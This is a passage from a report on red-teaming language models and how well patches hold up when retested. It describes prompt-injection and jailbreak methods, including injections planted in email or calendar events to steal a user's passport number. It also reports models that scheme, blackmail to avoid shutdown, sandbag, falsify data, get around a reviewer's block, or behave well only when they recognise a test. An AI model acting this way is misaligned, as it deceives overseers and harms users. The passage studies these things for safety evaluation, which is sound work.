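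One of the methods, the researchers' own, trains an attacker to produce prompts in proportion to how well they work, instead of always producing the most successful one, so its prompts stay varied. The copy patched with these prompts was the most robust against attacks from the other methods that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). None of the other five copies withstood attacks from this method.

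The weaker attackers show how a same-source retest can go wrong. One, trained only for success, wrote almost the same prompt repeatedly. These prompts worked on 98% of attempts against Gemma-2b-it but never against nine of the ten other models that Lee and colleagues tried. A patch could stop this attacker by blocking little more than one prompt, and a retest with the same attacker would then find almost no successful attacks. Another attacker, which received extra reward for novelty, found no working prompt for Gemma-2b-it. A developer using it would have measured a 0% success rate both before and after any patch.

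In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) found that a single patch worked much better against some families of attacks than others. They had a language model write harmful requests from the point of view of invented people, such as engineers or pharmacists, so that the requests read like ordinary professional questions. They then retrained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 of these prompts paired with refusals, plus 7,000 everyday instructions to keep the patched model from becoming too cautious.

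The in-family test used 820 prompts from the same generator, selected because they were especially hard to resist. The attack success rate fell from 70.37% to 0.37%, or from about 577 prompts to 3. The out-of-family results were mixed:

- ReNeLLM, which nests a harmful request inside another task such as completing code or filling in a table, fell from 44.55% to 19.35%.
- CodeChameleon, which disguises the request with a form of encryption, rose slightly, from 2.56% to 3.66%.
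- Plain harmful questions from a public dataset called BeaverTails fell from 1.57% to 0.14%.

Diao and colleagues consider the rise on CodeChameleon acceptable, and the starting rate was so low that there was little room for improvement. ReNeLLM is the better test because it had often worked before the patch. Its success rate fell by more than half, so the training carried over to another family, but nearly one attempt in five still succeeded. If a developer had published only the in-family result, readers would not have known this.

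Even the in-family result has two possible explanations. Diao and colleagues had used a much larger Llama model to judge whether the 820 hard prompts might lead to unsafe answers, and it flagged only 16% of them. The patched model may have learned to spot dangers that the larger one missed, or it may have learned to refuse questions written in that professional style. Its score on a general conversation test fell only from 7.2 to 7.0, but that test isn't designed to show whether the patched model would still answer a real pharmacist.

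### Broader patches in 2026

More recent methods draw on a wider range of attacks, and their gains have carried over better. In *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the attacker builds each prompt from a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a persuasive tactic, and comes to favour the ones that have worked. Liang and colleagues attacked and repaired both a small model with 1.7 billion parameters and the reward model that guides its training. The attacker exposed a weakness in 63.5% of its attempts on the original system, and in 4.3% during a second round of red-teaming after the repair.

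Liang and colleagues overstate the result when they say that this drop validates the "comprehensiveness" of the repair, because the attacker chooses from a fixed stock of topics, personas, goals and tactics. An attack that can't be assembled from those parts would not have appeared in either round. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this in listing the limits of their method, which covers only single text messages. It is also not meant to stop suffix attacks, in which a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

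Liang and colleagues' results on other collections of harmful requests are better evidence. The share of answers that a grading model did not rate completely safe fell from 21% to 3% on StrongReject and from 25% to 5% on HarmBench, both public benchmarks, and from 26% to 4% on a third collection, PKU-SafeRLHF. They also trained a comparison model on 10,800 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and 18% of its answers on that collection were still not rated completely safe. Training on the test's own source therefore helped less than training on varied attacks from an outside generator. Retests with the same kind of attack often make a patch look better than it is, but a patch based on poor findings can be weak even against that kind of attack.

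The repaired model was slightly less useful, wrongly refusing 10% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, up from 7%. When Liang and colleagues left out the training examples that discourage needless refusals, the StrongReject result improved further, to 1%, but wrong refusals rose to 19%. This second model would have scored better on a retest with only attacks.

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also automates the choice of patch. Three different attack generators start from harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a public collection, and use them to attack a model. An AI research agent then helps choose which successful attacks to train on and how. A new version replaces the old one only if it is safer on a validation test and has lost little of its usefulness, and the cycle then repeats. Zheng and colleagues ran the cycle on four models until no new version passed, which took between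 one and three successful rounds.

They tested the final versions on held-out WildJailbreak prompts and on two methods, H-CoT and X-Teaming, whose attacks were not used in training. H-CoT targets the reasoning that some models write out before answering. X-Teaming uses other models to plan a conversation of up to seven turns and adjust it as the target responds.

| Model | WildJailbreak (in-family) | H-CoT (out-of-family) | X-Teaming (out-of-family) |
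|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.05% → 0.45% | 72% → 4% | 80.50% → 16.98% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 85.15% → 2.60% | 98% → 18% | 100% → 27.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.15% → 0.70% | 100% → 0% | 98.74% → 37.74% |
| Safin-1 | 2.10% → 0.35% | 82% → 6% | 64.78% → 43.40% |

Patching cut the average success rate of X-Teaming, a demanding attack method that the patches had not drawn on, from 86.01% to 31.45%. Zheng and colleagues also ran X-Teaming against four leading models from other developers, and it succeeded 56.69% of the time against the most resistant, GPT-5.6-Luna. Automated patching can therefore protect against much more than the attacks used to create the patches.

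Anyone who used the in-family column to choose the safest of the four models would still have been misled. After patching, Safin-1 had the lowest failure rate on WildJailbreak but the highest against X-Teaming. Ministral had the highest failure rate on WildJailbreak and the second lowest against X-Teaming. When every model fails on fewer than 3% of the familiar prompts, the small differences between them are a poor guide to how often they will fail against other kinds of attack.

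The H-CoT results look even better than those for X-Teaming, but they deserve less weight. None of the H-CoT attacks went into the training data, so Zheng and colleagues describe the method as unseen during training. However, they used H-CoT results to choose between trained versions, and they state in an appendix that the results are "not independent held-out evidence". For the Qwen model, they kept a version from an early stage of training that failed on two of the 50 H-CoT requests (4%) over a later version that failed on four (8%). Choosing the version with the lowest failure rate on such a small test tends to favor one that was partly lucky, and its score then overstates its safety. An attack can therefore influence a patch without entering the training data, and a retest has full case independence only if its attacks were used neither for training nor for choosing the version.

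X-Teaming had no such role in the selection, but its results share a weakness with the others. The grading model that selected the successful attacks for training also scored the final safety tests. Zheng and colleagues counted an answer as a failure only if it received the most severe of five ratings. A patch that moved answers from the worst rating to the second worst would have lowered the attack success rate, even though the second-worst answers still contain prohibited content.

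These experiments give no fixed rate for estimating an out-of-family result from an in-family one. AutoRed's patch nearly eliminated in-family failures and cut those from ReNeLLM by a little over half. Liang and colleagues cut failures by 80% or more on all three outside collections. In ReSI, the failure rate against X-Teaming fell by 79% for Qwen but only 33% for Safin-1. Variety in the findings seems to help, and Lee and colleagues' experiment supports this most directly because they changed the attack method while keeping the model and the number of prompts the same. But the models, graders and outside tests differ too much between the studies to say how much variety is enough.

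### The refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published a figure of this type on 1 September 2026, shortly before it released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on "our set of cyber jailbreak evaluations", against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques that make the model more robust. The figure covers only the model's own refusals, which are one layer of protection alongside classifiers and account monitoring.

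The phrase "our set" shows that OpenAI controlled the test, but the announcement does not explain where the set came from. Its jailbreaks could be old findings, new attacks by the same internal attackers, public material or a mixture. The announcement also does not say whether OpenAI trained Astra on these jailbreaks or on others from the same families, how many requests the set contains, or how many attempts OpenAI allowed for each.

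The answer greatly affects how good Astra's remaining failure rate of 8.5% is. If Astra had trained on close relatives of these jailbreaks, 8.5% would be unimpressive next to the in-family results of AutoRed and ReSI, where well under 3% of attacks still worked. If the families were all new to the model, 8.5% would compare well with what those patches achieved against ReNeLLM and X-Teaming. Neither comparison is exact, because OpenAI's attacks may be much stronger or weaker than those in the academic tests.

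In the same announcement, OpenAI mentions that it replayed earlier jailbreaks and that its internal attackers ran a new wave of red-teaming. The prompts behind the 91.5% figure may or may not resemble those used in either exercise.

A stricter model would also score higher on such a set, even if it were no better at recognising attacks. OpenAI says it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, including for people doing legitimate security work. It gives no matching figure for how often Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse harmless cybersecurity requests, so readers cannot tell how much of the 32.5-point rise came from better judgement rather than greater caution.

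## Attackers who adapt to the patch

An attacker whose jailbreak fails against GPT-6 Astra will probably read the response and try something else. An adaptive retest imitates this by letting the attacker use each result to choose the next attempt. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses this feedback to distinguish adaptive attacks from static ones. A program that rewrites a prompt once without seeing the target's answer is static, even if the program is a language model. A follow-up question that the tester wrote in advance is also static.

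To interpret an adaptive retest, readers need to know what the attacker knew, how many attempts the tester allowed, and what counted as success. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) specifies all three unusually fully. The paper tests Gemini models against an attacker who plants instructions in an email or a shared calendar event to make the model send out a secret from the user's conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker may know what the user is likely to ask, but not the secret. They see the model's output in all three attack methods, and in two of them they also see how close the model came to doing what they wanted. An attack succeeds only if the model calls the function that sends the secret out. Shi and colleagues counted the queries used to develop each attack, then scored it on 500 held-out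 conversations.

### Why a fixed set gives only a lower bound

Let *s*(*a*) be the success rate of attack *a* against the patched system, and let *A* be all the attacks that an attacker could find with the resources they have. The attacker will use the best one, so their success rate is the maximum of *s*(*a*) over *A*. A fixed test set covers only part of *A*, so its best attack can't be better than the best in *A*. Leaving aside chance and grading errors, the highest success rate in the test set is therefore a lower bound on the attacker's. The reported attack success rate is normally the average over the set, which is usually lower still.

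An adaptive search also covers only part of *A*, so its result is also a lower bound, usually but not always a higher one. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, including warnings in the prompt and classifiers to detect injections. For each defence, they used three attack methods and compared attacks developed against the undefended model with attacks developed against the defended one. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 of the 24 comparisons, but the older attacks did better in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the attacker's search poor feedback while leaving the model vulnerable. An adaptive search that finds nothing may therefore have missed attacks that work, so a tester should also run the old attacks and report whichever result is worse for the system.

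### Twelve published defences

The gap between the two bounds can be very large. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used the model's gradients, others used an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, and others used a search in which a language model repeatedly altered the most promising prompts. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the automatic grader.

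Nine of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time. Three of the nine involved training a model on known attacks, so they are the closest to a patch built from red-team findings. For one of these, MetaSecAlign, the reported attack success rate was 2% on a fixed set of prompt injections, and the adaptive search raised it to 96%. The other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed every time.

PIGuard, a classifier that detects injections, held out best, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time. MELON runs the model a second time on a dummy task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action again. The search beat it 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. Nasr and colleagues used a different measure for the last defence, Data Sentinel. They got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80%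 accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

The attackers had some advantages that a criminal might lack. Against the classifiers, the search received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computing, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. The 96% therefore doesn't show whether MetaSecAlign made attacks slightly harder or a thousand times harder.

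They also compared people with the automated search on a subset of the defences. The people succeeded in every case and the search in 69%. But the figure for people is collective, so it doesn't show that a typical participant would have beaten the search.

CAISI's new attacks raised the hijacking success rate from 11% to 81% against a model already on the market, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor, so a retest with those attacks would have shown real progress. CAISI's red teamers developed the new attacks in a simulated office, but the attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments. A real attacker might therefore succeed without knowing much about the particular system.

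### Gemini after adversarial training

DeepMind's work on Gemini 2.5 comes closer to a complete patch-and-retest cycle. Shi and colleagues used their three attack methods to find working injections, had a model expand these into many thousands more, and paired them with safe responses for training. They first retested with 1,799 prompts that involved five tools left out of the training and contained injections they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

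They then reran the three attack methods against the new model. TAP explores a tree of rewrites and drops the weak ones. In Actor-Critic, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random text to the injection and keeps whatever helps. The table gives the success rate of each method's best injection for stealing a passport number.

| Method | Through email (in the training data), Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Through the calendar (not in the training data), Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
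|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The training lowered the average success rate across the six combinations from 89% to 42%, but it barely lowered TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

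The 18% and 94.6% figures differ partly because the first is an average over many injections and the second is the result for the best one. An attacker would send the best one, so the second figure is closer to the real risk in that scenario. The adaptive retest used the same three methods that had supplied the training material, so it had no method independence. It exposed the weakness anyway, because the attacker could look for what still worked.

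A warning in the prompt against revealing private information reduced attack success more than the training did. With the warning, TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that users sometimes want the model to share their details, for instance with someone they trust.

Shi and colleagues also report the number of queries. TAP took 4,320 queries to find its best calendar injection against Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 against Gemini 2.5. These counts don't show that the newer model is easier to attack, because each is the number of queries TAP took to find its own best injection, and those injections were not equally good. To compare effort, a tester has to fix the level of success first and then count the queries needed to reach it.

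### Effort as the measure

If each attempt takes effort *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected effort to get the first success is *c*/*p*. A patch that halves *p* doubles that effort. The patch in the earlier example, which cut *p* from 2% to 1%, barely showed in a test with 392 attempts, but it raised the expected number of attempts needed for a first success from 50 to 100. Measuring effort can therefore help distinguish between two systems that both eventually break.

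Redwood Research measured effort this way before ChatGPT existed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Over three rounds, contractors wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier would accept, and the researchers retrained it on them. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

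With the tool, contractors took 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they took 20 and 44 minutes. Each day of the main test, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor to a version of the classifier, without telling them which, so a gradual improvement in the contractors' skill would have affected all versions about equally.

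The team later said that its first public account of the project had been too positive. It had hoped for a system that never let an injury through, as far as anyone could tell. But the training had not reduced failures on randomly sampled text. In the published test, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages. The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' edits. Most of those edits were also borderline cases, with an injury implied or mentioned in passing. After publication, one researcher spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a passage that the classifier accepted, even though a character in it plainly dies a violent death.

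The 26 minutes is therefore the time needed to find a failure of any severity with a familiar style of attack. Finding a blatant failure might take longer, though an attacker with a new style would not necessarily need more time.

### From 10 minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a much larger difference. For certain categories of malicious request, the institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies of the institute gave the times as about 10 minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one.

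The testers broke the first model with a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes exclude the work of inventing it. The seven hours for the second model include the search for an attack that worked. Blocking that one public attack might have been enough to raise the measured time sharply, because the testers would have had to start looking for another. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the institute is working on better ones. Neither source says that the two models came from the same developer, so the 40-fold difference cannot be taken as a measurement of one patch.

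Luck is less likely to explain a difference this large than a smaller one. If an attacker has the same chance of success in every minute and two systems are equally hard to break, the second will take at least *r* times as long as the first with probability 1/(1 + *r*). This is about 2.4% for a 40-fold difference but 33% for a doubling, so a developer that timed one break before a patch and one after could easily measure a doubling even if security had not improved. Redwood's doubling is more trustworthy than one based on a single pair of times because it averages over many breaks. Its 95% confidence intervals with the tool were 12 to 14 minutes before training and 24 to 29 minutes after.

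### Pricing a jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI measured the effort of jailbreaking in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. The harmful requests covered five categories of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these categories. To save money, the team screened each attack on eight requests per category and dropped the weak ones before the full test.

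| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Timm and colleagues deliberately left adaptive attacks, which respond to the target, out of the leaderboard because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can work particularly well against the most robust models, which are the ones where the leaderboard's tests found nothing. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

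The dollar figures also depend on the accounting. Grok 4.5's announced price in the cyber category is $24, which is the money FAR.AI spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak but must be sure it is reliable would pay an estimated $206. An attacker who skipped the cheap screening would pay $954. The highest of these figures for a single model and category is 40 times the lowest, as large a gap as the one between the UK institute's two models. The order of the models, however, is the same under each method.

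The figures above $14,000 rest on a statistical shortcut. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. Since 1,000 random attacks produced no universal jailbreak, fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks should work. Timm and colleagues use this rate to derive the least an attacker should expect to spend. This minimum applies only to attacks assembled from the same building blocks. It is the same $14,200 wherever the random search found nothing, including biology for the two weaker models, so we can't use it to tell which of those safeguards is the hardest to break.

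The gap between models also depends on the attacker's skill. A random attack was 3.5 times as likely to be a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 as for Gemini 3.1 Pro (6.3% against 1.8%), while the expert's attacks were only 1.7 times as likely (77% against 46%). A patch could therefore force random search to make many more attempts but barely slow an expert.

### When the attacker changes too

Measured effort depends on both the system's resistance and the attacker's skill, and both may have changed by the time of a retest. If a patch doubles the work needed to break a system but the returning testers have become twice as fast, the measured time will stay the same and the patch will look useless. Better tools have the same effect. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, the institute's own attacks have become more sophisticated too. The 40-fold difference may therefore understate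 the improvement in safeguards, even though the ready-made attack on the first model exaggerates it.

Redwood addressed this by having the same people attack the old and new versions during the same period. A developer can do the same if it keeps the old version running.

Another solution is to use a fixed toolkit, so that the attacks don't adapt between tests. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on Grok 4.3 and, about two weeks later, on its successor Grok 4.5. The expert's attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four categories, Timm and colleagues found about as many on Grok 4.5 as before, or more. But a fixed toolkit becomes less informative as developers learn what is in it. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its results before publication so that they could improve their safeguards. If it reran the same attacks on a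 later model, it wouldn't know whether the developer had used them for the patch. FAR.AI plans to update its attacks, and will then need to run the new ones on older models to compare prices across editions.

The harm category matters as much as the passage of time. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes to get other harmful content. He attributes the gap to companies' investment in safeguards against a narrow set of requests. A single figure for the whole model would overstate its protection in some categories or understate it in others, and a developer that patches and retests only its biology safeguards learns little about its other safeguards.

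### Whether an unlimited attacker makes the test pointless

Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 defences, and Davies says his team has jailbroken every model it has tried. If a determined attacker always wins, a developer seems to learn nothing new from a failed adaptive retest. This objection is serious because the adaptive retest in the earlier worked example was informative only to the extent that a general fix passed it more often than a narrow one. With an unlimited attacker, neither fix would ever pass, so a failure would not help the developer tell them apart.

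The usual reply is that no attacker has unlimited resources, so what matters is how much time and money an attack takes. Shi and colleagues take this view, writing that defences mostly make manipulation harder and more expensive but leave it possible in theory. A good patch can pass a retest with a stated budget, such as 100 hours of expert work, while a poor one will often fail. If testers still break the system, the number of hours they needed is a useful result.

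Nasr and colleagues accept that many real security mechanisms are safe only because breaking them would take more computing power than anyone has. But they would not consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could break it in 24 hours. The disagreement is about how much effort an attack must take before a defence protects anyone. Seven hours of expert work would put off a casual user, but not a government. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave was until recently fairly pessimistic about such defences. He now thinks that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse, partly because of how well OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards have held up.

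One weakness of the reply is that an attacker has to pay only once to discover a jailbreak. FAR.AI broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 15 minutes because someone else had already found a jailbreak and posted it. Prompt injections can be even cheaper per victim. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to create a highly successful one against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, and an attacker could send the same text to any number of people. A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find is expensive if the developer blocks it the next day, but it may cost only a few cents per user if it circulates for months.

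## Models that learn to recognise the test

A patch can also change how a model behaves in tests generally. Training a model on its red team's findings exposes it to many examples of the team's tests, and it may learn to behave well when it recognises one. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

The problem is most serious when the red team is looking for misbehaviour that the model starts itself, such as lying about its work or sabotaging a task. To find it, testers usually put the model in an invented company with emails, tools and a tempting chance to do wrong. If all the training examples come from scenes like this, a model that always behaves well earns the same reward as one that behaves well only in such scenes, so training does not favour the first.

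### Three explanations of a pass

Suppose a model lied in 20% of test runs before a patch and in none afterwards. The patch may have removed the tendency to lie. It may have suppressed lying only on inputs similar to those in the findings, as a narrow patch against jailbreaks does. Or the model may still be inclined to lie but stop lying whenever it detects a test, whatever the test is about.

A same-source retest can't distinguish between these explanations, because all three predict that the model will pass. A tester has to vary both how closely the retest resembles the original findings and whether the model classifies the situation as a test.

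| Situation | Removed | Suppressed on similar inputs | Withheld during tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the findings, recognised as a test | Behaves well | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| Like the findings, taken for real use | Behaves well | Behaves well | Misbehaves |
| Unlike the findings, recognised as a test | Behaves well | Misbehaves | Behaves well |
| Unlike the findings, taken for real use | Behaves well | Misbehaves | Misbehaves |

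A model that misbehaves only when it does not detect a test may therefore pass a retest by a new team with new methods, because the new tests can be as easy to recognise as the old ones. Independence of case, method, tester and institution does not protect against this.

In practice the explanations can be partly true, and testers cannot decide what a model will take for real. They can make their scenarios more realistic, or sort the runs by whether the model mentions a test in its written reasoning. They may also be able to intervene inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that researchers can manipulate the internal signals of awareness by activation steering (altering a model's activations while it runs). A tester could dampen the signal and repeat a retest that the model had passed. If the misbehaviour came back, the most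 likely explanation would be that the model had withheld it during the earlier retest. Steering might also have disrupted something else, so the tester would need to steer the model in an unrelated direction as a control.

### Planted behaviour

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that training against discovered failures can hide a behaviour without removing it. They trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model answered with a hostile phrase if a marker indicated that it was in deployment. Red-team prompts sometimes drew out the phrase without the marker, and the researchers trained the model against those failures. It stopped using the phrase on the red team's prompts but kept using it when the marker was present. The training had taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the planted behaviour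 harder to find.

Replaying the red team's prompts would have shown complete success. The experiment shows that the usual remedy can fail when a model has a hidden trigger. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such triggers, since the researchers planted this one deliberately.

Knowing the trigger may not be enough either. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) prove that planting a triggered behaviour inevitably creates alternative triggers, which look different from the original but set off the same behaviour. They also found that defences which remove the original trigger often leave the behaviour in place, so a developer who retested only with that trigger would miss it.

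### Training against covert actions

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of misbehaviour that nobody had deliberately introduced into the models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing something else. The tests counted covert actions, in which a model misrepresents or conceals something that its users or developers would consider important.

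The researchers taught two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, explicit rules against scheming and had them review the rules before acting. They then tested the models on scenarios unlike those used in training. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. If the models had only learned to suppress scheming on inputs similar to their training scenarios, a thirtyfold drop on different ones would be unlikely.

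Withholding is harder to dismiss, because Digital Watch also reports that the models often became more aware of being evaluated. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* adds that the researchers established a causal link between this awareness and lower rates of scheming. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

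If test recognition explains the whole drop in covert actions, o3's rate in unrecognised runs stayed the same after training. That rate was at least 13%, because recognition lowers the rate and 13% was the average over all runs. If *w* is the share of runs in which o3 recognised the test after training, (1 − *w*) × 13% can't exceed 0.4%, so *w* must be at least 97%. If o3 recognised fewer tests than that, the training must also have improved its behaviour in runs that it took for real. This assumes that the unrecognised runs were similar before and after training.

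The improvement was much smaller in the study's most realistic scenarios. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Find Scheming Across Leading AI Models* reports that deception fell by about half in scenarios representative of real ChatGPT use. Withholding would produce such a gap, but so would suppression if everyday conversations differ more from the training scenarios than the other tests did. The two reductions may also be in different kinds of deception.

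### Anthropic's blackmail scenarios

Anthropic has published a clearer case of a known test entering training. In 2025 it reported that models from several developers, including its own, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the results when the company trained against such scenarios.

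They had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations with a similar structure, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. On three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the training text brought it to about 1%.

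None of this training reduced misbehaviour on held-out automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making the model much better in general. Their result fits suppression better than withholding, because the audits were also tests. A model that had learned to behave well in any test should have improved on them, unless they were harder to recognise as tests.

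Another set of training data consisted of conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant is never tempted itself. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations lowered the rate on the three tests as much as 85 million tokens of the lookalike scenarios had. The resulting model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. A low score on the blackmail test could therefore come from training that carried over to other situations or from training that didn't, and it was impossible to tell which from the score alone.

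Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the lookalike scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with Sonnet 4, because the later models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways.

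Kutasov and colleagues still think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak. They object to doing so when the test represents a much broader failure, as a blackmail test does.

The question of withholding also arose with Sonnet 4.5. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions* reports that the model showed awareness in about 13% of automated test transcripts, and that Apollo warned this could partly explain its low deception rates. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that awareness was not the main cause, because the model also improved on parts of the evaluation that could have come up unchanged in real use, which it had no way to recognise as tests. This is good evidence that withholding isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out suppression, which Anthropic's later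 results point to.

### Awareness in the 2026 models

Apollo has continued to measure how often OpenAI's models mention in their reasoning that they may be in an alignment test.

| System card | Model under test | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 22.1% | 17.3% (early GPT-5.4), 11.7% (early GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 16% (Sol) | 43% (a GPT-5.5 checkpoint) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort | 27.7% (GPT-5.5, at the same effort as the 41.1%) |

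The figures are comparable only within a row. GPT-5.5 appears in all three rows, at 22.1%, 43% and 27.7%, so the rate must depend heavily on the version, the tests or the settings. The data can't support the conclusion that awareness dipped in July and then more than doubled, as reading down the middle column would suggest.

One of the GPT-5.5 tests shows how a model's awareness of being tested can undermine a pass. Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50% on a set of questions, to see whether it would sandbag, or underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model answered 99.6% correctly, but showed moderate or stronger awareness in 52% of these runs and in none of the control runs without the incentive. The incentive, which the test requires, seems to have revealed to the model that it was being tested. GPT-5.5 may have no inclination to sandbag,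 or it may have recognised what Apollo was looking for.

Astra's results have the same weakness. In a simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that it was aligned or misaligned, because its awareness of being tested was high and the testing had lasted only three days.

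### Metagaming

OpenAI tracks a broader behaviour that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. A model can do this without concluding that it is in a test, for example by reasoning about which checks will run on its code. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI writes that tests in which a model verbalises metagaming "can be treated similarly to contaminated evals", meaning tests that the model saw during training. A retest with full case independence can therefore need as much caution as one without it.

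OpenAI measured metagaming by having another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the models' written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed slightly more than GPT-5.5 across a group of tests, and especially often on impossible coding tasks. Not all metagaming affects the result. For example, if a test measures whether the model follows an instruction to write in capitals, reasoning about how its code will be checked may do no harm.

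For Astra, OpenAI separately reports "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. The grading model has to infer that link from the written reasoning, so OpenAI cautions that the label does not establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

Two of Astra's alignment tests were created after its training, so OpenAI is unlikely to have trained the model on them. One begins just after an automatic reviewer has blocked an action. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. The other puts obstacles such as access errors in the model's way. Sol tried to get around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra's lower rates are evidence against suppression, at least in its narrowest form, but a model that recognised the tests could have produced them by withholding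 the behaviour.

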